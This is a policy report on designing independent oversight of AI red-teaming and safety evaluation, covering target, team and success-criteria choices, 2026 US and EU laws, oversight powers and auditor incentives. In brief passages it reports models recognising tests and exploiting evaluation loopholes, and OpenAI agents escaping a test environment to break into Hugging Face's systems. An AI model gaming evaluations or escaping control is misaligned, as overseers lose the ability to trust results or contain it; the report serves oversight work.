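# Independent oversight of AI red-teaming and safety evaluation: how to design it

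## What red-teaming is and who makes its choices today

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find harmful or unintended behaviour. The attackers may be people, AI models, or both working together. They usually start with instructions about what the system must not do, then try one approach after another until one works. For instance, they might rephrase a request that the system has refused, or present it as fiction. The developer (the company that builds the system) can then try to fix the failures the attackers find.

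The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in the 1960s the US military used it for the players who modelled the Soviet Union, against a blue team that represented the United States. Computer security practitioners borrowed the term for authorised attacks on a network and broadly agree on what it involves, but AI practitioners do not. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", which rules out very little. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, on systems that included Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4, and found no agreement on scope, structure or how to judge the result. In December 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing where participants conceded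 that red-teaming still had no best practices (CSET, 2025).

Safety evaluation covers any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do or can be made to do that bears on harm. Red-teaming is one kind of safety evaluation and deals mostly with what a system can be made to do. An evaluator is the person or organisation that carries out the tests.

A chatbot that answers patients' questions can be benchmarked, red-teamed or audited. To benchmark it, testers ask it a fixed set of medical questions and compute a score, which they can compare with other chatbots' scores on the same questions. Members of a red team try to talk the chatbot into recommending a dangerous dose. They have no fixed questions, so two teams may try quite different things. An auditor checks whether the company has met a standard, such as a law or its own safety policy, and may do so without sending the chatbot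 any messages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three in much the same way.

In practice, red-teaming overlaps with auditing and benchmarking. Auditors can use red teams as one of their tools. Red-teamers increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts judged to have succeeded, which makes the exercise look like a benchmark even though it lacks a fixed set of questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative information, and that the new percentages depend on who judges success and how they define it.

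### Three choices behind every result

*Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, February 2024) argues that what a red team finds depends on who sets its targets, who is on it and who defines success. The executive order had left these choices vague and treated red-teaming mostly as a technical procedure that needed guidelines, but the paper argues that they all involve questions of values and power.

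Targets are the harms, behaviours or parts of the system that the team is told to investigate. If nobody puts discrimination on the list, the system can look fair simply because no one tried to make it discriminate. A very exact list also does damage, because testers who are busy working through it stop looking for problems nobody foresaw, and finding those is much of the reason for having a red team.

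Fazelpour and colleagues' essay uses a healthcare chatbot to illustrate the choice of team. AI engineers from a competing company would spot different weaknesses than an academic lab would, and both would explore different concerns from a team put together by advocacy groups for underserved patients. The essay doesn't describe specific findings, so the following ones are hypothetical. The engineers know how such products are built, so they might find a way to retrieve someone else's records through the connection to the appointments database. They also have a commercial interest in an embarrassing result. The academics might put one dosage question in two hundred wordings and chart where the answer changes. The advocates might ask what their members ask, such as how to make a month's insulin last six weeks, and get only a suggestion to call their specialist. The other teams would probably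 never ask that question, and an engineer who saw the answer might not log it as a failure.

Whether an attack succeeded depends on the success criteria, the rules for what counts as a successful attack. People agree that a system has failed if it reveals someone's social security number. They agree less on how toxic a reply must be to count as a failure, or how long a team must keep failing before it may judge an attack unsuccessful. Determining whether a bioweapon recipe would even work takes expertise.

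Fazelpour and colleagues therefore argue that whoever makes these choices should disclose them and the reasons for them, and that the public should have a say "at least in some cases". They also want an independent oversight mechanism to make sure that both continue. Otherwise, they warn, companies can use a loosely defined exercise to certify themselves and become "the gatekeepers to the means of their accountability".

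The essay offers examples but no data, and the existing data support its diagnosis better than its proposed remedy. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowdworkers on short time limits tended to focus on risks where harmful output was easy to produce, while hand-picked experts chose other risks and explored them in more depth. Two years later, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the instructions alone. They took five real sets, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute among others, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models. Although the attacker, attack method and judge stayed the same, the success rate varied with features such as the length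 of the instructions and whether they included examples. The researchers conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

Their attackers were language models, which the researchers point out are known to be sensitive to wording, so the size of the effect on human teams is unknown. Neither group tested whether independent oversight would improve the choices.

### What a clean result is worth

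A successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, but red-teaming can never prove that it has none, because failed attacks show only that those particular attacks failed. CSET advises treating the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also says that independent evaluations provide a snapshot. CSET notes that when a company promises to red-team a model for safety, people often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe, though red-teaming only attempts to measure safety and does not improve it.

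A clean report on the hospital's chatbot can still miss failures. The team worked from a list of attacks and had a deadline, but members of the public can try other things and have more time. If the testers attacked the language model by itself, they learned nothing about failures that arise when it exchanges data with the hospital's other software. The developer may also update the model next month, and the results may no longer apply. Statistics can set an upper limit on the failure rate for attacks like the ones the team tried, but not for a question about insulin that nobody thought to ask.

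Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a clean result is almost no evidence of how it will behave with patients.

Nobody can judge a finding of "no serious failures found" without knowing the targets, the team and the success criteria behind it. Control over those choices matters because a developer that wants a clean report can get one without falsifying anything, by choosing convenient targets, giving the team too little time or defining a pass generously.

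### Who decides now

AI developers make most of the choices about red-teaming today. Anyone can attack a public chatbot, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessment relies on publicly available products and information. But outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or examine anything beyond the public product. According to the paper, developers typically grant this permission through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

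The companies also decide whether to invite outsiders at all. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Developers can fairly say that they let outside testers choose how to attack a model, but that freedom doesn't extend to choosing which risks to test. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise describes assessments in which the assessor picks the method. For GPT-5, however, OpenAI coordinated the outside assessments across risk areas from deception to offensive cybersecurity, and an evaluator who thought the main danger lay elsewhere had no obvious way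 to add it. A company's priorities can also shape the work without explicit instructions. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers at outsourcing firms described their job as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, a description that leaves little room for the insulin question.

Developers still make most of the choices about red-teaming, although public pressure rose in 2026 after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers and had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026). In November OpenAI named four outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at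 all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of their teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the article's tone, but Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, described the restrictions on its work in its own announcement. OpenAI's answer, reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), is that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

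Outside testing can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. But they worry about incentives, because the company that decides whether a system is too risky to release is also racing to release it. They describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

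### Testing and overseeing

Several kinds of body already have a part in red-teaming and its oversight. Developers have their own board-level overseers, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Contracted evaluators do a defined piece of work under an agreement with the developer. For example, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its staff, as six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now do at Anthropic. Government institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models on behalf of the state. Licensed verifiers, also known as independent verification organisations, check systems against set criteria under a public authority's licence. Fathom,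 a group that promotes this model, argues for it in its newsletter *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Law and politics now create some of the demand for such bodies. An Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and OpenAI has accepted independent assessments under a White House accord.

Most of these bodies test or check. An oversight body, as this report uses the term, reviews the choices behind the tests and the evaluators' work, but does not test systems itself. If an evaluator reports that 40 of 500 attempts to extract a dangerous dose from the chatbot succeeded, the oversight body asks why nobody attacked it in Spanish, who decided to leave the patient groups out, and why a reply counted as a pass whenever it ended with advice to see a doctor.

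The argument for separating the two jobs is that an organisation that picks the targets and runs the attacks would otherwise be reviewing itself. Accounting has a similar division. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI based on this model, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, goes further and would separate writing safety specifications, running test infrastructure and doing the evaluations, with no AI company funding the specifications. But an overseer that never touches the system relies on records that other people keep, and it can miss a bad test with good paperwork unless some of its members know how to run tests.

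In OpenAI's new programme, Transluce comes closest to this role. The research lab will examine the company's own alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI approves in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can have access to. The developers' board-level bodies can also review choices, but they are part of the companies that make them.

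Taking part in a joint evaluation does not guarantee control over its design. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the three published joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 test, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show it running any model. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over content, which means adding tasks or languages to a framework that someone else has set. Anyone invited to join an oversight body can ask which kind of authority is being offered, because a body that can only add content has no control over the choices it is meant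 to review.

The work of building such a body, or of judging one that exists, runs roughly in this order:

1. Set up the oversight body and give it powers.
2. Choose, pay and check the evaluators.
3. Review what they test.
4. Review who is on the red team.
5. Review what counts as a failure or a pass.
6. Get access inside the developer.
7. Publish the choices and the findings.
8. Choose which safety trade-offs go to the public, and how to ask.
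9. Turn the public's answers into decisions.

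## Setting up the oversight body and giving it powers

An oversight body may ask a developer why nobody red-teamed a hospital's chatbot in Spanish. If the developer stalls or ignores the question, the body's options depend on its legal basis, which can be a voluntary pledge, a contract, a statute or a regulator's authority. Many arrangements combine these.

A pledge is the quickest arrangement to set up. The developer promises to cooperate, and the oversight body can request anything but has no power to enforce its requests. The developer can withdraw whenever it chooses, though it would get some bad press.

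Under a contract, the body can sue to enforce whatever the developer agreed to, such as handing over every test plan two weeks before testing starts. But if the confidentiality clause has no exception for regulators, the body may learn of a serious danger and have no right to report it. Usually only the parties can enforce a contract, so patient groups can't. The developer can also let the contract expire.

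A statute can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. But the legislature that passed it can repeal it, and in a federal country the national legislature can override a state or provincial statute. A statute may also require tests without assigning anyone to review the results.

A regulator has its own staff and can demand documents, impose fines and sometimes take a product off the market. Normally only lawmakers can abolish a regulator, but a government that dislikes a public body can change its budget, leadership or brief. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a brief that stressed innovation and national security.

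### The law in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

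The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". For now the accord is a pledge, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The company picks the auditor, who assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", so the auditor would not check for dangerous dosage advice if the company never intended to look for it.

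Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. It requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the comparable laws in California and New York don't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is titled, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028 each must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises.

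If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A bigger weakness is that the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, so a developer that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it can pass.

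California's two new laws regulate evaluators but don't require developers to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency's grounds for suspending an organisation must include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and cybersecurity lapses. A developer sued for harm can use an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

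Earlier drafts went further, with two proposals that were left out of the signed law. Under a 2025 version, private bodies could certify AI models and decertify those that fell short, following plans that the attorney general could not modify, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. In July 2026 the bill still provided for a state AI standards and safety commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

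The companion law covers people who audit compliance with California's own AI rules. They must register with the same agency from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor's team must collectively have the expertise the audit needs, and its report must list anything it did not assess and any material gaps in its access.

Among the state laws, Connecticut's pilot comes closest to public review of success criteria. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), an organisation that wants to verify AI models must propose the harms it will check for, the acceptable level of each risk, and the metrics and targets for judging whether a model meets that level. Applicants therefore write the first draft of the standards, although *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,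 2026) describes them as set by the state. The Department of Consumer Protection runs the pilot from October 2027 to March 2031. The state can approve up to five verifiers, and no developer has to use them.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the verifiers. It would also override some state laws and shield verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audit and reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent.

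The European Union combines a voluntary code with a regulator. Developers who sign the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most capable models. Signatories may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must report those criteria and their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

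| Instrument | Who must take part | Does an outsider review targets, team or criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | No. An auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | No. The auditor checks compliance with thresholds that the developer chose |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The state reviews a verifier's methods and expertise in general, but not each test |
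| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state AI law, from 2029 | No, though the auditor must field a competent team |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | The state reviews the harms, risk levels and metrics that verifiers propose |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large developers | CAISI would write evaluation frameworks and standards |
| Great American draft | Frontier developers | CAISI would license the verifiers |
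| EU code and AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | The Commission can question all three and commission its own evaluation |

### Government institutes as overseers

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI look like good candidates for the job. They have staff who can run tests, and governments can show them classified information about weapons. Developers already give them access to models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In a June executive order, Trump asked for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

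However, both institutes test models themselves, so they would be reviewing their own work. Both also depend largely on developers' consent, and ministers can redirect them. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American process is also hard to judge from outside. Its framework for reviewing frontier models was still unpublished in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. The institutes are better suited to testing models and receiving the oversight body's warnings than to being the oversight body.

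### Dividing the work

Kalkar and three colleagues offer a detailed plan for who should do what. Two of the four work for Humane Intelligence, a company that runs red-teaming exercises, so they would gain from a bigger market for evaluation, although many of their proposals would restrict evaluators. The plan is based on four principles.

- **Findings are evidence, not verdicts.** Evaluators report what they found. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what should follow.
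- **Those who set rules do not apply them.** Lawmakers decide which systems need independent evaluation, and standards bodies decide what to test against. Neither runs tests.
- **Those who apply rules do not police themselves.** A separate body designates evaluators, checks samples of their work and penalises bad work. An arbitrator settles disputes about access, and a panel of uninvolved evaluators examines disputed findings.
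- **Those who pay do not control.** Companies pay into a shared fund and do not pick their evaluator.

For the hospital's chatbot, a standards body would define what counts as a dangerous answer before anyone ran a test. The evaluator would report how many attacks succeeded, and the oversight body would point out that every attack was in English. The hospital or its regulator would then decide whether to switch the chatbot off. CAISI would fit this scheme badly because it already tests models, and the two federal proposals together would also have it write the evaluation standards and license the verifiers.

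The plan needs many institutions, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of them don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work. They also describe a small pool of qualified evaluators who share social and professional networks with developers' staff. If the same few dozen people fill all the new posts, the separation will be mainly formal. A designer with a modest budget could keep the principles and use existing institutions, such as an arbitration service.

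The second principle is also hard for an oversight body with real powers to follow. If the body orders a test in Spanish, for example, it writes part of the rule that it will later judge the evaluator against. One remedy is for the body to point out the gap and let the evaluator decide how to fill it. If the same gap appears in many plans, the body should ask the standards-setters to change the general rule.

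### Five powers, from comment to halt

An oversight body could comment on a test plan, require additions to it, order a retest, refer a matter to a regulator, or halt a release.

An oversight body doesn't need a law to comment on a developer's tests, and developers are likely to accept this power. Because the body can't delay anything, it won't be blamed for a late launch. But a developer can ignore the comments and still tell journalists that an independent panel reviewed its tests. Requiring the developer to answer every comment in writing, with reasons, by a fixed date adds little work and leaves a record that outsiders can check. If most answers are just "noted", the power to comment isn't working.

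Requiring extra tests adds the least work before testing starts, when including attacks in Spanish takes a few more days rather than a second exercise. The developer keeps all its own tests, but it can fairly object that a body that doesn't pay for the testing will keep adding to the list until testers have no time for anything else. The body also becomes less willing to criticise a plan it helped write. Limiting the number of additions and requiring written reasons for each would ease most of these problems.

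Sometimes a good testing plan is carried out poorly, and only a retest will show it. Kalkar and colleagues would make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense, and would keep a reserve in the shared fund to pay a different evaluator for a second review. They borrow the idea of a second review from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. The main objection is that retests take time. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading labs release a new model about every two months, so a six-week retest may concern a model that is about to be replaced. Developers would also want to know in advance what triggers a retest order, and Kalkar and colleagues concede that the threshold still needs to be defined.

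An oversight body that cannot impose penalties can refer a matter to a regulator that can, handing over its evidence and leaving the regulator to decide. In the EU, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. Developers may share less with a body that could report them, but publishing the grounds for referral in advance would reduce this problem. In the United States, a regulator with the right power can be harder to find. The Illinois attorney general, for example, can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for leaving Spanish speakers out of its red-teaming, unless the framework promised to include them.

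The power to halt a release can prevent harm when a developer won't listen, and the threat of it would make developers take the milder powers more seriously. But the overseer would have to decide whether releases go ahead, and would face lobbying and lawsuits over those decisions. Wrongly halting a release also harms people, such as patients who would have had no other source of advice. And the power doesn't prevent harm before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed a bill under which the US government would act only if an evaluation found "imminent catastrophic risk". A halt at that point would be urgent and probably late.

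The power to halt a release should belong to a public authority that voters can hold to account and courts can overrule. The oversight body could have the power to delay a release briefly, perhaps for ten working days, while the authority decides. A body whose powers come from a contract can realistically ask for the right to comment, get answers, require some additions and refer matters. To run retests, it also needs money and guaranteed access.

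### Escalation

Before going to a regulator, the oversight body will usually want to raise its objections with someone senior to the people it deals with day to day. It can take them to the independent board committee that each signatory of the White House accord has promised, which hears from outside auditors. The body's founding document should say that unresolved objections reach this committee by a fixed date, in the body's own words, and that the committee replies in writing. The directors still work for the company and may side with management, but there will be a written record that they were told.

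Reporting to government is less direct. In Illinois the developer, not the auditor, sends the audit report to the state, and may redact it first. An oversight body could also use the channel that the state must set up for the public to report critical safety incidents. However, most such incidents involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened, and a bad test plan would not qualify as one. The Illinois act protects developers' own safety staff if they report a danger, but not outside reviewers, who would need that protection in their contract. In California anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state from 2029, and auditing firms may not punish employees who do.

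### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known precedent for a company submitting to an outside body is Meta's Oversight Board, which since 2020 has ruled on what Facebook and Instagram should remove. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, which it started with $130 million for six years and added to in 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust's own legal entity, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees on fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member on its own. It can still decline to refill the trust, and Kalkar and colleagues consider the Board wholly reliant on Meta's goodwill for its future.

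Meta has bound itself to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. It must respond publicly to the Board's wider policy recommendations but may reject them. In 2023, the Board ruled that Meta should have removed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta took it down. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, and Meta refused.

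The Board has also had trouble getting information from the company. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Later that year the Board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily.

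Meta's Oversight Board has changed the outcome of many cases, but Meta still decides its own rules. An overseer of red-teaming with the same powers might get one failed test rerun and have no say over the next test plan. It would also depend more on the developer for information, because few outsiders see a test plan, whereas anyone could watch the Hun Sen video that the Board ruled on. A trust like the one that funds the Board is worth setting up if the developer commits money for long periods and cannot time its payments to follow a favorable report. The overseer's binding power should cover recurring choices, such as whether every test plan must include the languages that patients speak.

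### Who checks the overseer

An oversight body can become lazy or captured like any other institution. The simplest protection is to stop any one party from appointing a majority of its members, whether or not some seats go to the public. Members who serve a single fixed term don't have to seek reappointment, and staggered terms prevent a new government or chief executive from replacing everyone at once. Members should be removed early only for reasons in the founding document, and only if someone outside the developer agrees. An oversight body also needs the fixed terms, conflict disclosure and recusal rules that Kalkar and colleagues ask for in the committee that would assign evaluators.

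An oversight body can't use its powers without adequate funding. Connecticut's department must run its pilot "within available appropriations", so lawmakers could underfund it without repealing anything. Illinois instead charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of running its law, which is a steadier source of money. Kalkar and colleagues would not put the body inside government by default, because of salary caps and political shifts. They point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, as a private model. But a private body without public authority would need another source of money and power, most likely developers.

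Those affected by the body's decisions need a way to appeal. California's registry has a usable procedure. Before the agency removes an auditor, it must give written notice with its reasons and a chance to fix the problems or contest the reasons. Developers should get the same before a retest, but the process should be short enough that the model isn't obsolete by the end. Patient groups should also be able to appeal, because a group whose proposed target was rejected has as much reason to object as a developer whose launch is delayed.

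Outside reviewers should also look at the body's work every few years, perhaps by rereading a sample of the test plans it approved and listing the failures that later came to light. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a harder test for evaluators, borrowed from forensic laboratories, which is to slip simulated cases into routine work without telling anyone. Someone could test the oversight body the same way, by submitting a plan with an obvious gap to see whether it notices. Between reviews, outsiders can watch for simpler signs of trouble, such as members leaving soon after criticising the developer, money arriving late after a harsh report, or years of comments without one serious disagreement.

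### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

The founders must also decide which harms the body may look at. The Illinois act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Both federal proposals also focus on catastrophic risks. A chatbot that gave bad insulin advice to ten thousand patients would fall outside the Illinois definition, because the harm would come from separate conversations and involve none of those acts.

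There are serious arguments for a narrow remit. Catastrophes can't be put right afterwards, and only a few companies build models that could cause them. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and medicine, lending and employment already have regulators. A body that rules on bias or misinformation will also attract accusations of political censorship, which could lose it the support it needs for work on bioweapons. A survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues cite, gives some support to a narrow remit. Its respondents found independent verification useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight fell short.

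Kalkar and colleagues argue for a wider remit. They think concentrating on catastrophe lets developers' priorities determine which questions are asked, while hospitals, schools and employers go without evidence about the tools they have bought. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. The harm also depends on how a model is used. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office listed psychological harm to children, bias, fraud and job displacement among the risks when it made the case for SB 813.

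Much of the argument for a narrow remit is about how much work testing takes. Checking a chatbot for every everyday harm, for example, would require many specialists. An oversight body does not test, so it can handle a wider remit than an evaluator. It can ask in one meeting who left patient groups out of an evaluation. It should still give catastrophic risks a separate panel, with security clearances and its own agenda, or complaints about everyday harms will crowd out discussion of risks such as pathogens.

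A wider remit needs a limit, and the oversight body shouldn't set it alone. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need independent evaluation, using criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether existing regulators can assess the system. The hospital's chatbot is a strong candidate by the first two criteria because its users are ill and a wrong dose can kill, even though a single answer is unlikely to hurt more than one of them.

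## Choosing, paying and checking the evaluators

Anthropic picked METR as its embedded evaluator, and OpenAI picked its four outside assessors. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to judge the model leniently, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. The developer can invite someone else next time, and other evaluators will notice if it does. Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of the developers they audit, but the developers will still choose and pay them.

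Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies grade how safe investments are, and the banks that assembled mortgage-backed securities paid them for the grades. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top AAA grade from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky subprime mortgages, investors relied on the grades, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

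*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit rating agencies. One compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The other study found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

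In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge clients upfront. A bank could no longer withhold the fee over a bad rating, but it could still go to a different agency next time.

Reputation gives evaluators a reason not to favor developers, since a developer gains little from a good report by an evaluator whom nobody believes. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with a few large auditors, but add that in the United States even very concentrated markets haven't kept reporting reliable without regulators. AI evaluators also have few other clients to turn to if they lose one, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

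### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor. The auditor visits once in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and files a report with the regulator.

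The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, capped each team at 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

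The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and kept the other 240 on the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the colleges would repeat 20% of the readings, but not which ones.

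In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. Only 56% of the colleges' readings met the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85% within it, a false pass for roughly 29 readings in every 100. Under the new system, auditors falsely passed about 5 in every 100, a drop of 81%.

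When auditors misreported, they most often gave a reading just under the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some misreporting continued.

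In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, so the difference did not arise simply because more honest firms had volunteered for the new system.

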